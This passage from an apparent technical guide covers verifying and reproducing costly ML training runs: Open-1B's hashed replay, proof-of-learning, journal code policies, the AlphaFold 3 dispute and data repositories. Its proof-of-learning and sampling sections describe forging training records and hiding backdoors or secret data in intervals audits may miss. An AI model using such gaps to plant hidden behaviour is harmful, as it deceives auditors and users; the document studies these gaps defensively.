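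If a model is so large that nobody can afford a reference run, the original team should replay two or three intervals before publication, preferably on different hardware, and publish the errors. The replay would also show whether any files are missing from the archive while the team can still add them.

A replay that matches the archived run within a tolerance does not prove which data the team used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to replace some training examples with others while keeping the updates almost identical. This limitation matters most in disputes about whether a particular document was in the training data.

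The intervals must also form one continuous run that leads to the final model. *SciCheck* as published does not enforce this, so a trainer could submit intervals from one run and the final model from another. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, enforces it by using one sequence of saved states, in which the end of each interval is the start of the next. The first state must match the declared starting model and the last must match the delivered one. A reader can check all of this by comparing hashes, without running any training.

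### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn, which develops systems for decentralised machine learning, released Open-1B, a language model whose training outsiders can check at every step. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. The release includes the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. Each hash covers the batches, weights, optimiser values and gradients, so an auditor can see exactly where a replay departs from the record.

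An auditor with one device has to imitate the whole cluster, which consisted of six machines with eight GPUs each. For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step. The replay of one such step goes as follows:

1. The program loads the saved state and finds the right place in the data. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so it is the same for one device as for 48.
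2. It calculates the gradients for the first GPU's six batches and averages them.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adds the results in a fixed order and averages them.
4. After repeating this for the other five machines, it combines the six results in the same order as the cluster did: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
5. It averages the total, updates the weights and compares the new hash with the published one.

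Even an average of six values can differ in the last digit between devices, because an ordinary processor divides by six, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one-sixth. Donaghy and colleagues therefore make every device multiply by the same stored value.

The release does not give a replay time for one device, but its speed tests allow an estimate. Eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens and about a day for 100 steps. The whole run would take one H100 about 2.4 years and cost about $110,000 at the August 2026 price used earlier. An auditor checking step 157 has to start at step 100, because only every hundredth state is public.

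Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing this work among many volunteers. They do not report how many steps outsiders have checked so far or, as Rhyner and colleagues point out, any replay on a different number of devices. The best published evidence that replay works comes from the training run itself, which stopped and restarted six times. The team compared hashes for the steps repeated after each restart. This tests repeatability on the same kind of hardware, which is easier to achieve than matching the hashes on a laptop.

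Reproducibility slowed the training about fivefold. On all six machines, optimised PyTorch processed 1.14 million tokens a second and Gensyn's software processed 217,500. Calculating the hashes reduced this to 169,400, making the total slowdown 6.7-fold, although the team expects to remove most of the hashing overhead by moving that work to the GPUs. At these speeds, PyTorch would have finished in about four days instead of 28, and the GPU time would have cost about $24,000 instead of $166,000.

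For the same money, a team could have trained the model almost seven times with ordinary software and different seeds. Those runs would be better evidence for a claim about the recipe, but bitwise reproducibility is more useful for checking what went into one particular model. Storing the saved states costs far less. About 810 states, at 10 bytes per parameter, take up 13 TB, which would cost about $29,000 for ten years in Google Cloud's Standard class or $1,700 in Archive.

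Because of the extra cost, the team used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the training to save time, and the final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version. The team could also afford only a tenth as many tokens as the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B used. Open-1B averages 50.1 on ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2.

Every audit depends on RepOps, the library that fixes the order of operations. RepOps is Gensyn's proprietary software, so the company that made the claim also controls the means of checking it. According to Gensyn's documentation for REE, a related product, parts of REE come from the company's servers under its own licence. If RepOps became unavailable, auditors might be unable to replay the run exactly, even though the weights and data would survive. With a full written specification of the arithmetic, others could write a second implementation and look for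 errors that RepOps reproduces identically on every machine.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Most archived runs cannot be reproduced bit for bit, so researchers have developed other ways to test a training record. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for owners who want to show that a stolen model is theirs, and for customers who pay someone else to do the training. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the order of the data and hashes of the examples. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, then replays the intervals in each epoch where the weights moved furthest. It chooses these intervals because a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints leaves a large jump between them, while honest training usually moves the weights in small steps.

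The scheme assumes that forging a record takes at least as much computing as training the model. Later researchers found forgeries that need less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), co-written by members of the original team, describes some of them. An attacker can choose starting weights that pass as random but are close to those of the stolen model. Alternatively, they can alter or reorder the training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction.

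*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) counters both attacks by taking these choices away from the trainer. Its method hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short random number and uses the result to seed both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document therefore changes both. An attacker cannot design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction without knowing what the weights will be when the model reaches it.

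Their second tool uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For each example, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

In GPT-2 and Pythia models, memorization of a training example was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on it, and then faded. If someone fakes a checkpoint by averaging two real ones, this peak is missing. If someone joins two runs, the model after the join shows no memorization of the data from before it. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The test needs only the weights, the data and the data order, so it suits archives that have no full training states.

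A verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised data that the trainer never disclosed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the training data for one interval, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than normal and a replay of that interval exposed the addition. They acknowledge that a modest addition in a few intervals could still go undetected, as could a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). The method also cannot check reinforcement learning, because it requires a fixed data order and the data in reinforcement learning do not exist in advance.

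*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which two or more trainers do the same job and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The trainers compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the interval where they diverged. They rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, narrowing the disagreement to a single step, and then compare hashes for each operation within that step. The referee recalculates only one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. With 20 checkpoints per round, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run.

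If at least one trainer is honest, Verde's referee will accept the correct result. But at least two trainers must do the full run, using arithmetic that gives identical bits on their different machines. An early version of RepOps, which provides this arithmetic, added 67% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 and 374% on an older T4, and it supported only one GPU at a time. Verde is therefore better suited to outsourced training than to checking an archived run that nobody can afford to repeat.

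| Scheme | What the checker does | What it relies on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Replays the largest weight changes | Forgery costs more than training | Published attacks forge records cheaply |
| Choi and colleagues | Tests memory of recent data, replays suspicious intervals | The data fix the seed and the order | Small additions and backdoors |
| Verde | Finds the first disagreement and recalculates one operation | One honest trainer, identical arithmetic | All trainers may be dishonest |
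| Open-1B | Replays steps and compares hashes | Correct software, willing auditors | Steps that nobody replays |

Arun and colleagues, several of whom also work at Gensyn, argue that the first two schemes lack rigorous guarantees and suit only low-value tasks. This criticism is fair when somebody has a strong motive to cheat, but most readers of a scientific archive worry more about mistakes, such as a mislabelled checkpoint or the wrong data file. An approximate replay can catch many of these. A short cryptographic proof that a computation followed its instructions can give a stronger guarantee, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation.

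### How many intervals to check

Suppose that a share s of a run's intervals is false and a checker replays k of them at random. If every false interval fails when somebody replays it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 1% of the intervals are false, the probability that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The formula slightly underestimates this probability for a run with few intervals, because the checker never draws the same interval twice. If eight of Open-1B's roughly 810 intervals were false, 300 checks would find at least one about 98% of the time.

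A single false interval is much harder to find. With k checks, the chance of finding it is k divided by the number of intervals, so checking 300 of 810 would find it only 37% of the time. The costs below are for Open-1B, at the speed and price estimated above.

| Intervals checked | 10% false | 1% false | One false out of 810 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | $1,400 |
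| 30 | 96% | 26% | 4% | $4,100 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 12% | $13,500 |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 37% | $40,600 |

Thirty checks are enough to expose a run that someone largely made up. They offer little protection against a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues note that a backdoor can take only a few examples, so it could fit into one interval. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false interval, auditors would have to replay 770 of the 810. Volunteers who want to cover the whole run should divide the intervals among themselves, because if each picked one at random, they would need about 5,900 replays on average to check every interval.

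The formula holds only if the trainer cannot predict which intervals will be checked. The team should therefore publish the hashes of all its checkpoints before the checker draws the intervals, using a random number generated after publication. *SciCheck* has a loophole because it can reveal the choices one epoch at a time. Once the last interval has been drawn, a trainer who is still working knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

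Chance also matters when there are few checks. *SciCheck* tested runs that were 10% fabricated, using ten checks on each. The formula predicts that about 35% of such runs will pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network.

The example schedule for the 7-billion-parameter model provides much weaker evidence because only four short intervals can be replayed. They cover 0.8% of the updates, and the team chose them in advance. Matching results on all four would show that the archive works and that the code and data belong together. They would provide little evidence about the other 99.2% of updates, so a team that expects accusations of fraud should keep many more full states.

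A checker who suspects a mistake rather than fraud can replay the intervals around any jump in the loss, restart or manual change in the log, where errors are most likely, instead of choosing intervals at random. A few ordinary intervals are still worth replaying for comparison.

### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay repeats the team's mistakes, so it can match the original run even when the training code is faulty. In an earlier attempt at Open-1B, a fault in the 8-bit attention code set some gradients to zero, which the team noticed because the overall gradient kept growing. An auditor replaying that run with the same software would have reproduced each wrong gradient exactly, and every hash would have matched.

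A replay also reproduces any faults in the training data. A perfect replay of Marin's abandoned final phase, for example, would have included the GSM8K test questions again. A full audit can confirm which documents a model was trained on, but somebody still has to examine them to judge whether they are accurate, balanced or lawfully obtained, and Open-1B's training mix contains 332 million. Donaghy and colleagues argue that a full audit lets people be certain which biases a model may have, but that certainty would also depend on examining the documents.

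Replay also stops at the final checkpoint, so it cannot detect a faulty scoring script or an unfair comparison with another model. Finding those errors requires re-evaluation and re-analysis. Replay also does not reveal how many other runs the team tried. Choi and colleagues deliberately let trainers vary part of the seed so that they can run several experiments, and a team could publish a flawless record of only its luckiest run.

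Finally, the record has to cover all the training that produced the model people use. Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining. If a company fine-tunes such a model before release, the audited checkpoint is only the starting point for the released model, and the record must also include the data, states and hashes from fine-tuning.

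## What journals and conferences ask authors to release

Readers can replay part of a run, or test the finished model, only if the original team has released the necessary files. Journals and conferences can make this a condition of publication, and many now have written rules about it. These rules concentrate on code and data, which works well when readers can run the code themselves but is not enough when a single run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

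### Bronze, silver and gold standards

A proposal by Heil and colleagues, published in *Nature Methods* in 2021, directly addresses expensive work. It sets out three standards for machine learning in the life sciences. *Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research* (Edmunds, Nogoy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most general of the proposals in a special issue on the subject.

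| Standard | What authors provide |
|---|---|
| Bronze | Public data, trained weights and code, with the code in an archival repository |
| Silver | Everything in bronze, plus installation with one command, fixed random choices, and a record of the order of the scripts, the hardware and the running time |
| Gold | Everything in silver, plus a single command that repeats the whole analysis, from downloading the data to drawing the figures |

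Even the bronze standard requires weights, partly because retraining may not recreate them, even with the fixed seeds that the silver standard adds.

The gold standard becomes less useful as runs get more expensive. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, running the single command would cost about $306,000. The authors probably won't have tested it from start to finish, because they would have to pay for the run twice. A reader who can't afford to run the command gains little from having one command rather than twenty, although the script still documents every step in order.

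A team whose model is expensive to train could instead provide separate commands for re-analysis, re-evaluation, a short partial replay and full retraining. Workflow software such as Snakemake helps because it can start from saved intermediate results rather than repeat the steps that produced them. The team could then test everything except the full training run before publication.

For compute-intensive work, Heil and colleagues similarly recommend that authors publish intermediate outputs so that others can verify the final results without repeating the whole analysis. They also suggest a small demonstration, such as a notebook that runs the trained model. They do not specify which intermediate outputs to publish, so a team could release its cleaned dataset but no predictions, checkpoints or logs, and still claim to have followed the advice.

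The bronze standard also contains an exemption that suits small models better than large ones. When researchers train several models with different settings to find the best, known as a hyperparameter sweep, they need not publish the weights of the extra models if others can reproduce the results without them. Hardly anyone can afford to reproduce the results when each trial costs $306,000. Keeping ten sets of weights (140 GB) for ten years in Google Cloud's Standard class would cost about $310, while training the ten models again would cost about $3 million. A team that withholds these weights should at least list every trial in its run table, since the claim that one setting was best depends on how the others performed.

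### What the current rules cover

The table below compares the bronze standard with six sets of rules and checklists. "Not named" means the official description does not mention the artefact by name, though a broad term such as "data" may cover it.

| Rule | Code | Weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Training logs | Calculated values | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze standard | Required | Required | May count as intermediate outputs | Not named | Intermediate outputs, for costly work | Journals, if they adopt it |
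| *Nature* journals | Statement and access for reviewers required, public release encouraged | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Reviewers, if they choose to |
| *Science* | Required | Not named | Not named | Not named | Required as data, with a stronger rule on plotted values from 2026 | A contractor has measured compliance after publication |
| *PLOS Biology* | Required | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Editors and reviewers have access to the code |
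| NeurIPS | Encouraged | One of several accepted routes | Not named | Not named | Encouraged, as generated data | Reviewers read a checklist |
| REFORMS | Covered under computational reproducibility | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Authors, referees or journals that adopt it |
| DOME at *GigaScience* | Authors state where it is available | Authors state whether the configuration is available | Not named | Not named | Performance measures, with confidence intervals | Curators check that the form is complete |

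None of the six current rules and checklists mentions training logs or intermediate checkpoints, and none requires weights in every case. MLPerf, by contrast, requires a log in its own format with every result. The rules' emphasis on code may help explain why, in the audit of binding-affinity models, weights were missing more often than code.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and its sister journals, requires a code availability statement in every research article whose conclusions depend on newly developed code (*Our Code Policy*). It strongly encourages authors to release the code publicly, and does not accept a GitHub link alone because the link provides no permanent identifier. Reviewers at any Springer Nature journal may ask for the code, but the *Nature* journals require authors to submit it. Pastrana (2026), the executive in charge of the *Nature* journals, says in the presentation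 *Supporting Open Code* that this requirement applies only to papers in which code is central.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* also publishes reusability reports, in which researchers apply previously published code to a new dataset or problem. Pastrana (2025), in *Supporting open science practices*, presents these reports as a way to encourage reuse. They can also expose faults in the original work, but only when other researchers have the time and computing power to reuse it.

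*Science* has a stricter written policy. Authors must include all data and code in the article or deposit them in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security or personal privacy (Science, 2025). PLOS Biology's *Code Sharing Policy* also requires public code unless specific legal or ethical restrictions prevent it.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, but authors can answer "no" to a question and explain why. The instructions give the example of leaving out error bars because calculating them would take too much computation. Reviewers can't reject a paper simply because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

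For a new model, the checklist accepts either a way to use the model or a way to reproduce it, for instance with an open dataset or instructions for building one. Access to a closed model may be limited to registered users. A reader with access to a hosted model can test the published scores until the company changes or withdraws the model, but learns nothing about its training. If the model is expensive to train, a reader who has only instructions must pay for that training to check the scores.

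The checklist's questions about compute are more useful for judging expensive work. NeurIPS asks for the type of hardware, the compute used by each run and an estimate of the total. It also asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more compute than the reported experiments. Authors don't have to say how much more, so a reviewer who suspects selective reporting should ask for the figure.

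Authors could also give reviewers much more evidence than reviewers usually need to ask for. NeurIPS (2026) allows a ZIP file of up to 100 MB with each submission. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter model are 140 times the limit, but a table of 400 runs, 10,000 predictions and the full text of the corresponding answers would total about 41 MB. The 80 MB training log would probably fit too after compression. Authors can therefore supply nearly everything needed for a re-analysis before the conference accepts the paper.

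The last two rows of the table concern research that applies machine learning to other sciences. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 32 items in eight sections. It covers computational reproducibility and problems such as data leakage, in which information about the test data enters training. Authors and referees can use it voluntarily, and journals can require it. Edmunds and colleagues point out that it does not cover research on machine-learning methods themselves, so it would not apply to a paper that introduces a new language model.

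DOME (data, optimisation, model, evaluation) is a set of questions for authors about their use of supervised learning in biology. The journals *GigaScience* and *GigaByte* have used it in peer review for 55 submissions. According to GigaScience Press' *Trust and Transparency in Reporting Machine Learning* (2024), data curators look for submissions that use machine learning and check that authors have answered the questions fully enough. Reviewers can see the answers, and the published dataset links to them. These checks should catch missing descriptions of how authors split their data or chose their settings, but a complete form doesn't prove that the answers are correct or that the code runs.

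More checklists may not help much. Edmunds and colleagues cite a count of at least 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI alone between 2009 and 2023, and warn that the number and complexity of standards make them hard to use in peer review. For expensive runs, a short list of required files would be more useful than another long questionnaire.

### How far authors comply

*Science* hired the company DataSeer to measure compliance in 2,680 papers published between 2021 and 2024. DataSeer's software searched the papers for signs that the authors had produced and shared data or code. *Science* then compared the results with publicly available figures for two other publishers.

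| Publisher | Papers sharing data | Papers sharing data in a repository | Papers sharing code, out of those that generated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | 69% | 56% | 41% |
| PLOS | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Taylor & Francis | 24% | 11% | 8% |

All the *Science* papers had a data availability statement, so the statements alone show little about what authors released. The 41% figure for code probably understates compliance, because DataSeer counted a paper as generating code if it mentioned a programming environment or command-line software. That would include papers that used standard software and had no new code to share. The search for shared code could also overstate compliance, because it was based on links and file descriptions and didn't test whether the code worked. A reviewer on PREreview noticed unexplained shifts from year to year, and considered the documentation adequate for a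 blog post but not for a full scientific study.

The survey also found that authors did not routinely share the values behind their plots. According to *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, published by STM, a trade association for academic publishers, *Science* planned to strengthen its requirements for sharing these values from 2026. This would help people check expensive experiments more than most changes to code policy would. A similar rule in 2022 would have required DeepMind to release the Chinchilla losses, which others had to reconstruct from the colours of a plot.

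Much higher compliance is possible. *Nature Computational Science* requires code during review, and its editors help authors prepare it. Pastrana reports that the code for all 205 research articles the journal had published since its launch in 2021 was public and had a permanent identifier. But the journal publishes far fewer papers than a large conference, which would find it hard to give each author the same attention. Researchers who choose a computational journal may also be more willing to share code.

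Reviewers don't always examine the code they can access. Pastrana reports that about 25% of reviewers at the Springer Nature journals that collected this information said they had checked the code. If every paper had three reviewers, each with an independent 25% chance of checking, 42% of papers would have their code checked by nobody. The real share is probably higher, because reviewers are likely to concentrate on papers with well-prepared code. Reviewers who reported checking the code may have done anything from reading a few files to running the analysis.

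These surveys do not count weights, checkpoints or logs. The closest evidence comes from the audits described earlier. In one of them, a survey of 51 scaling papers, only 17 papers provided measured scores or checkpoints.

### When reviewers cannot run the experiment

Some systems and supercomputing conferences go further than journals by asking a committee to test the authors' artefacts. Authors whose papers are accepted can usually choose whether to apply for this review, and those who succeed receive a badge. SC26, the 2026 edition of a major supercomputing conference, works with the research platform Chameleon Cloud to give authors and reviewers a shared place to test the artefacts.

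A shared platform can't reproduce every machine. SC25, the previous edition, asked authors to describe their artefacts and give step-by-step instructions for reproducing the main results. It also warned that reviewers sometimes cannot run an experiment because GPUs are unavailable, a computing centre is under maintenance or time is short. The committee promised to judge such cases fairly on a "best effort" basis. SC21 acknowledged that most reviewers cannot independently check results from the leading machines, but argued that artefact evaluation can be particularly effective in those cases. That makes sense, since few other people will ever be able to check these results.

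Artefacts that work and results that reviewers have reproduced often earn separate badges. sysartifacts, a website for systems conferences, lists 54 artefacts from EuroSys 2026. All were available and functional, but reviewers reproduced the results of only 29. The badges do not show whether reviewers of the other 25 got different results, ran out of time or lacked the hardware, so a reader should not treat a missing badge as evidence against the paper.

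SPLASH, a conference on programming and software, awards its highest badge, "Results Reproduced", only if the committee can replicate all the claims in a paper, though it may leave out minor claims for very good reasons. A main claim that depends on a million-dollar training run isn't minor, so the authors would have little chance of this badge however complete their archive was.

Authors can still offer reviewers a scaled-down experiment, as in the paper on training across four supercomputing facilities. For the 7-billion-parameter run, the 100-million-parameter model priced earlier might be suitable, and it costs about $4.40 to train. Training it would show that the data, training and evaluation code work together, but would not reveal problems that appear only late in a long run, such as the jumps in loss during Marin's run.

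Outputs from the full-size experiment let a reviewer check the published figures, but they provide no evidence that the code produced them. Where possible, authors should offer these outputs and the final weights, along with a small version of the experiment that reviewers can run to test the code. A reviewer who runs only the small version should state its size in the report, so that readers don't mistake it for a check of the main result.

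A written report can give more detail than a badge, including which experiments a reviewer ran, on what hardware and with what changes. One member of the SC25 committee published a separate *Reproducibility Report for SC25 Paper X-MoE*, about software for training large mixture-of-experts models on supercomputers.

NeurIPS has also started to reward checks made after publication. Its *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is now an official track of the conference. Researchers first publish their study in the journal TMLR, and the track welcomes failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* accepts studies of papers published at leading venues since 2025. The track gives researchers a reason to do work that rarely counts as novel, but it does not pay for their computing.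 They will probably choose results they can afford to test, unless the expensive ones come with released weights or calculated values.

### AlphaFold 3

*Nature*'s rules came under public scrutiny on 8 May 2024, when the journal published the AlphaFold 3 paper without code or weights. Google DeepMind had developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's research. DeepMind had released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs.

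Readers received pseudocode, a description of the algorithm that a computer can't run, instead of code. They could also use a website for non-commercial work, which the company limited to ten predictions a day and later to 20. At ten a day, one user would need 29 days to run a benchmark the size of CASF-2016, which has 285 protein–molecule pairs. Many such tests couldn't be run at all, because the website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules.

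One of the paper's reviewers, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had asked for the code repeatedly and never received it. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Dunbrack told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and then did not get a chance to review the revised paper. Dunbrack and nine other researchers objected in an open letter, which had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

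In the letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that withholding the code had weakened peer review and that *Nature* had failed to enforce its own policy. They were particularly concerned that nobody could test one of the central claims, about predicting how new drug-like molecules behave. They estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. Even then, with such restricted access to the original, a team might still be unable to tell whether its version was equivalent. They also pointed out that training is becoming too expensive for universities, so academics can't easily replace a model that a company withholds.

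*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in a statement quoted by Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal allows exceptions after considering factors such as biosecurity, and then works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. An editorial later that month said that companies fund most of the world's research and often do not publish it, so journals should encourage them to submit their work for peer review.

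DeepMind's own statements give little support to the idea that biosecurity was the main obstacle to releasing AlphaFold 3's weights. *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion article by a doctoral student in Undark, notes that the company never gave biosecurity as its reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice-president of research, spoke instead of protecting Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. John Jumper, a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, reportedly told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risks. That conclusion may have assumed that people would use the model only through the restricted website, so it does not prove that releasing the weights was safe.

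The argument about encouraging companies is stronger. If *Nature* had insisted on the code, DeepMind might have published a report on its own website, with no outside review. Critics such as Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University reply that the journal applied a double standard, because it expects academics to provide their source code. A paper in *Nature* also gives readers the impression that experts have tested its claims, but in this case the experts couldn't run the model.

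After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised on social media to release the model for academic use within six months. *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* (Callaway, 2024) reported the release in *Nature* that November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could obtain the weights, and only on request, according to the passage that Human Progress quotes.

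The six-month delay was far shorter than the three years outsiders waited for a checkpoint in the AlphaChip dispute. Until the release, though, readers had to take the main results on trust, and even afterwards researchers outside universities could not check them with the original weights. The developers promised the release voluntarily. *Nature* could have made it a condition of acceptance, with a fixed date and a copy of the files already in a repository.

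### Reasons for withholding artefacts

Journals and conferences generally accept privacy, commercial interest and the risk of misuse as reasons for withholding artefacts. Each reason justifies withholding some files, but rarely all of them.

| Reason | Files it may justify withholding | What the team could still release |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Personal data, and weights that could reveal them | Code, aggregate results, logs without personal details, weights trained with privacy protection |
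| Commercial interest | Weights, training code, proprietary data | Scores for every run, predictions on public tests, access for reviewers |
| Misuse | Weights, dangerous data or instructions | Results of harmless tests, logs, weights for approved researchers |

Privacy is the most widely accepted reason for withholding artefacts. Heil and colleagues recommend controlled access for personal data, but only with explicit approval from the journal, so that it doesn't become another form of "available on request". They also argue that authors who can't share data must share the model, because the code would otherwise have nothing to run on. But a model's weights can leak training data. A team can reduce this risk by training with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit how much any one person's record influences the model. The team has to decide this before training, because adding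 the protection later means training again.

Journals differ on whether commercial interests justify withholding code. Pastrana (2026), in *How to share your research code openly*, lists commercial limitations alongside privacy and legal ones. Authors should state the restriction, the reason for it and how to request access. *PLOS Biology* recognises only legal and ethical restrictions, so a company that withholds code only to keep it from competitors would have to publish elsewhere or obtain an exception.

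Commercial interest is a weak reason for withholding calculated values. A competitor can't run a model from a table of its test predictions, though it might learn something from a full set of training losses. Under the *Nature* policy, a company with a good reason to keep its weights private could still let reviewers run them on its own servers, which would have addressed Dunbrack's complaint.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for withholding weights, because a company can't recall them once people have copied them. NeurIPS asks authors to describe safeguards for high-risk models, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. In 2023, DeepMind instead published the code for AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, in *Science* but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Undark's article recommends the same for AlphaFold 3, on the grounds that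 researchers could rebuild the model with enough effort but others could not copy it quickly.

This compromise becomes less useful as training costs rise. If retraining costs $4,000, a university can afford to check the result, but many people with bad intentions can afford to retrain the model too. If it costs $40 million, almost no one in either group can. For expensive models, it is therefore better to give selected outsiders access to the original weights and let them publish what they find.

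An availability statement should name each missing file and explain who can obtain it, how to apply and how long a decision should take. The phrase "upon reasonable request", which the AlphaChip paper used for its code, includes none of these details.

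## Choosing a repository and keeping large files usable

The archive planned earlier for the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 1.4 TB, and the platform that most readily accepts deposits of that size makes the weakest promise to keep them. Most teams will therefore have to divide a large archive between two places. They will also have to prepare the files so that people can still open them in ten years.

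### What the repositories offer

General research repositories accept files from any field and give each deposit a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that links to a web page describing the deposit. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, is free. It allows 50 GB per record, any number of records, and another 150 GB for each user to distribute among them, according to its help page *Manage storage quota*. Figshare's *Account Limits* lists a free limit of 20 GB, and the company sells larger deposits as Figshare Plus. Dryad, a non-profit whose curators check each dataset, charges a single fee based on size, according to its *Submission costs*.

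Hugging Face is a commercial platform for sharing and running models. Its *Storage limits* page describes free public storage as "best-effort", with larger allowances for paying users.

| | Size limits | Charge | Deletion and changes | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | 50 GB and 100 files per record | None | Depositor can delete for 30 days, then only with a justified request | Lifetime of the repository |
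| Figshare | 20 GB free, up to 5 TB in Figshare Plus | $1,225 per 250 GB in Figshare Plus, paid once | In Figshare Plus, staff handle file changes after 12 months | Lifetime of the repository |
| Dryad | 100 files, listed prices stop at 2 TB | $150 to $12,162, paid once | Dryad handles take-down requests | Indefinite |
| Hugging Face | 500 GB per file, plus a limit per account | Free within limits, then from $12 per TB a month on top of a paid plan | Owner can delete at any time, unless the files have a DOI | None given with its storage limits |

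Zenodo's current deletion rules date from December 2025. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains that a deleted record leaves a "tombstone" page, so that citations still lead somewhere. The biodiversity panel IPBES, which recommends Zenodo to its experts, says the repository will last as long as CERN does. Figshare guarantees publishers ten years of availability.

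The next table applies these prices to three deposits from the earlier examples. The Zenodo figures assume that the depositor uses all of the extra 150 GB for the deposit. The Figshare figure for 1.4 TB assumes that the listed rate continues above 1 TB, where customers have to ask for a quote.

| | Final weights, 7 billion parameters (14 GB) | Final weights, 400 billion parameters (800 GB) | Full schedule, 7 billion parameters (1.4 TB) |
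|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Free | Free, in at least 13 records | Free, in at least 25 records |
| Figshare | Free | $4,900 | About $7,350 |
| Dryad, no sponsor | $520 | $6,077 | $12,162 |
| Dryad, partner's large-data fee | $259 | $4,347 | $8,809 |
| Hugging Face PRO | Within the plan's 10 TB | Within the plan's 10 TB | Within the plan's 10 TB |

For the full schedule, Figshare and Dryad charge two to four times the price of ten years' storage in Google Cloud's Standard class, but their fees include the DOI, a check by staff and free downloads for readers. Some universities pay part of the fee. NC State University Libraries' *Dryad Data Repository* lists no charge to the university's researchers for deposits up to 50 GB, which would be enough for the smaller model's final weights.

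A single payment also suits a research grant. The grant ends long before the archive does, and someone would have to keep paying a monthly subscription after that. Figshare charged $875 per 250 GB in December 2025 and has since raised the price by 40%, but anyone who had already paid owes nothing more.

Hugging Face has changed its terms too. In December 2024, julien-c (2024) posted that under the company's policy, public storage was free and, barring blatant abuse, unlimited. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced paid add-ons for public storage in February 2026. The company now asks that large uploads be as useful to the community as possible, as measured by likes or downloads, and suggests other platforms for datasets that nobody is likely to reuse. Archived checkpoints fit these terms poorly because most may go unopened for years until somebody disputes a result.

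Zenodo has practical limits as well. According to *Infrastructure*, CERN runs it as a "marginal activity" alongside its physics systems, on a 5-petabyte disk cluster. The 80 TB schedule for the 400-billion-parameter model would fill 1.6% of that cluster and need about 1,600 records. The quota does not forbid this, but a team with an archive that large should arrange storage with a computing centre or pay for it.

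### Universities, computing centres and specialist collections

University archives often keep files for a fixed minimum period and then review whether to keep them longer. The University of Amsterdam calls ten years a commonly used minimum. The University of Reading's *Preservation Policy* allows the archive to withdraw a dataset after a review, but the archive keeps the description indefinitely. Under the University of Bath's *Retention Policy*, datasets are not removed automatically when their retention period ends. National centres can have similar rules. NERC EDS (2025), the UK's environmental data service, keeps data for at least ten years after the research ends.

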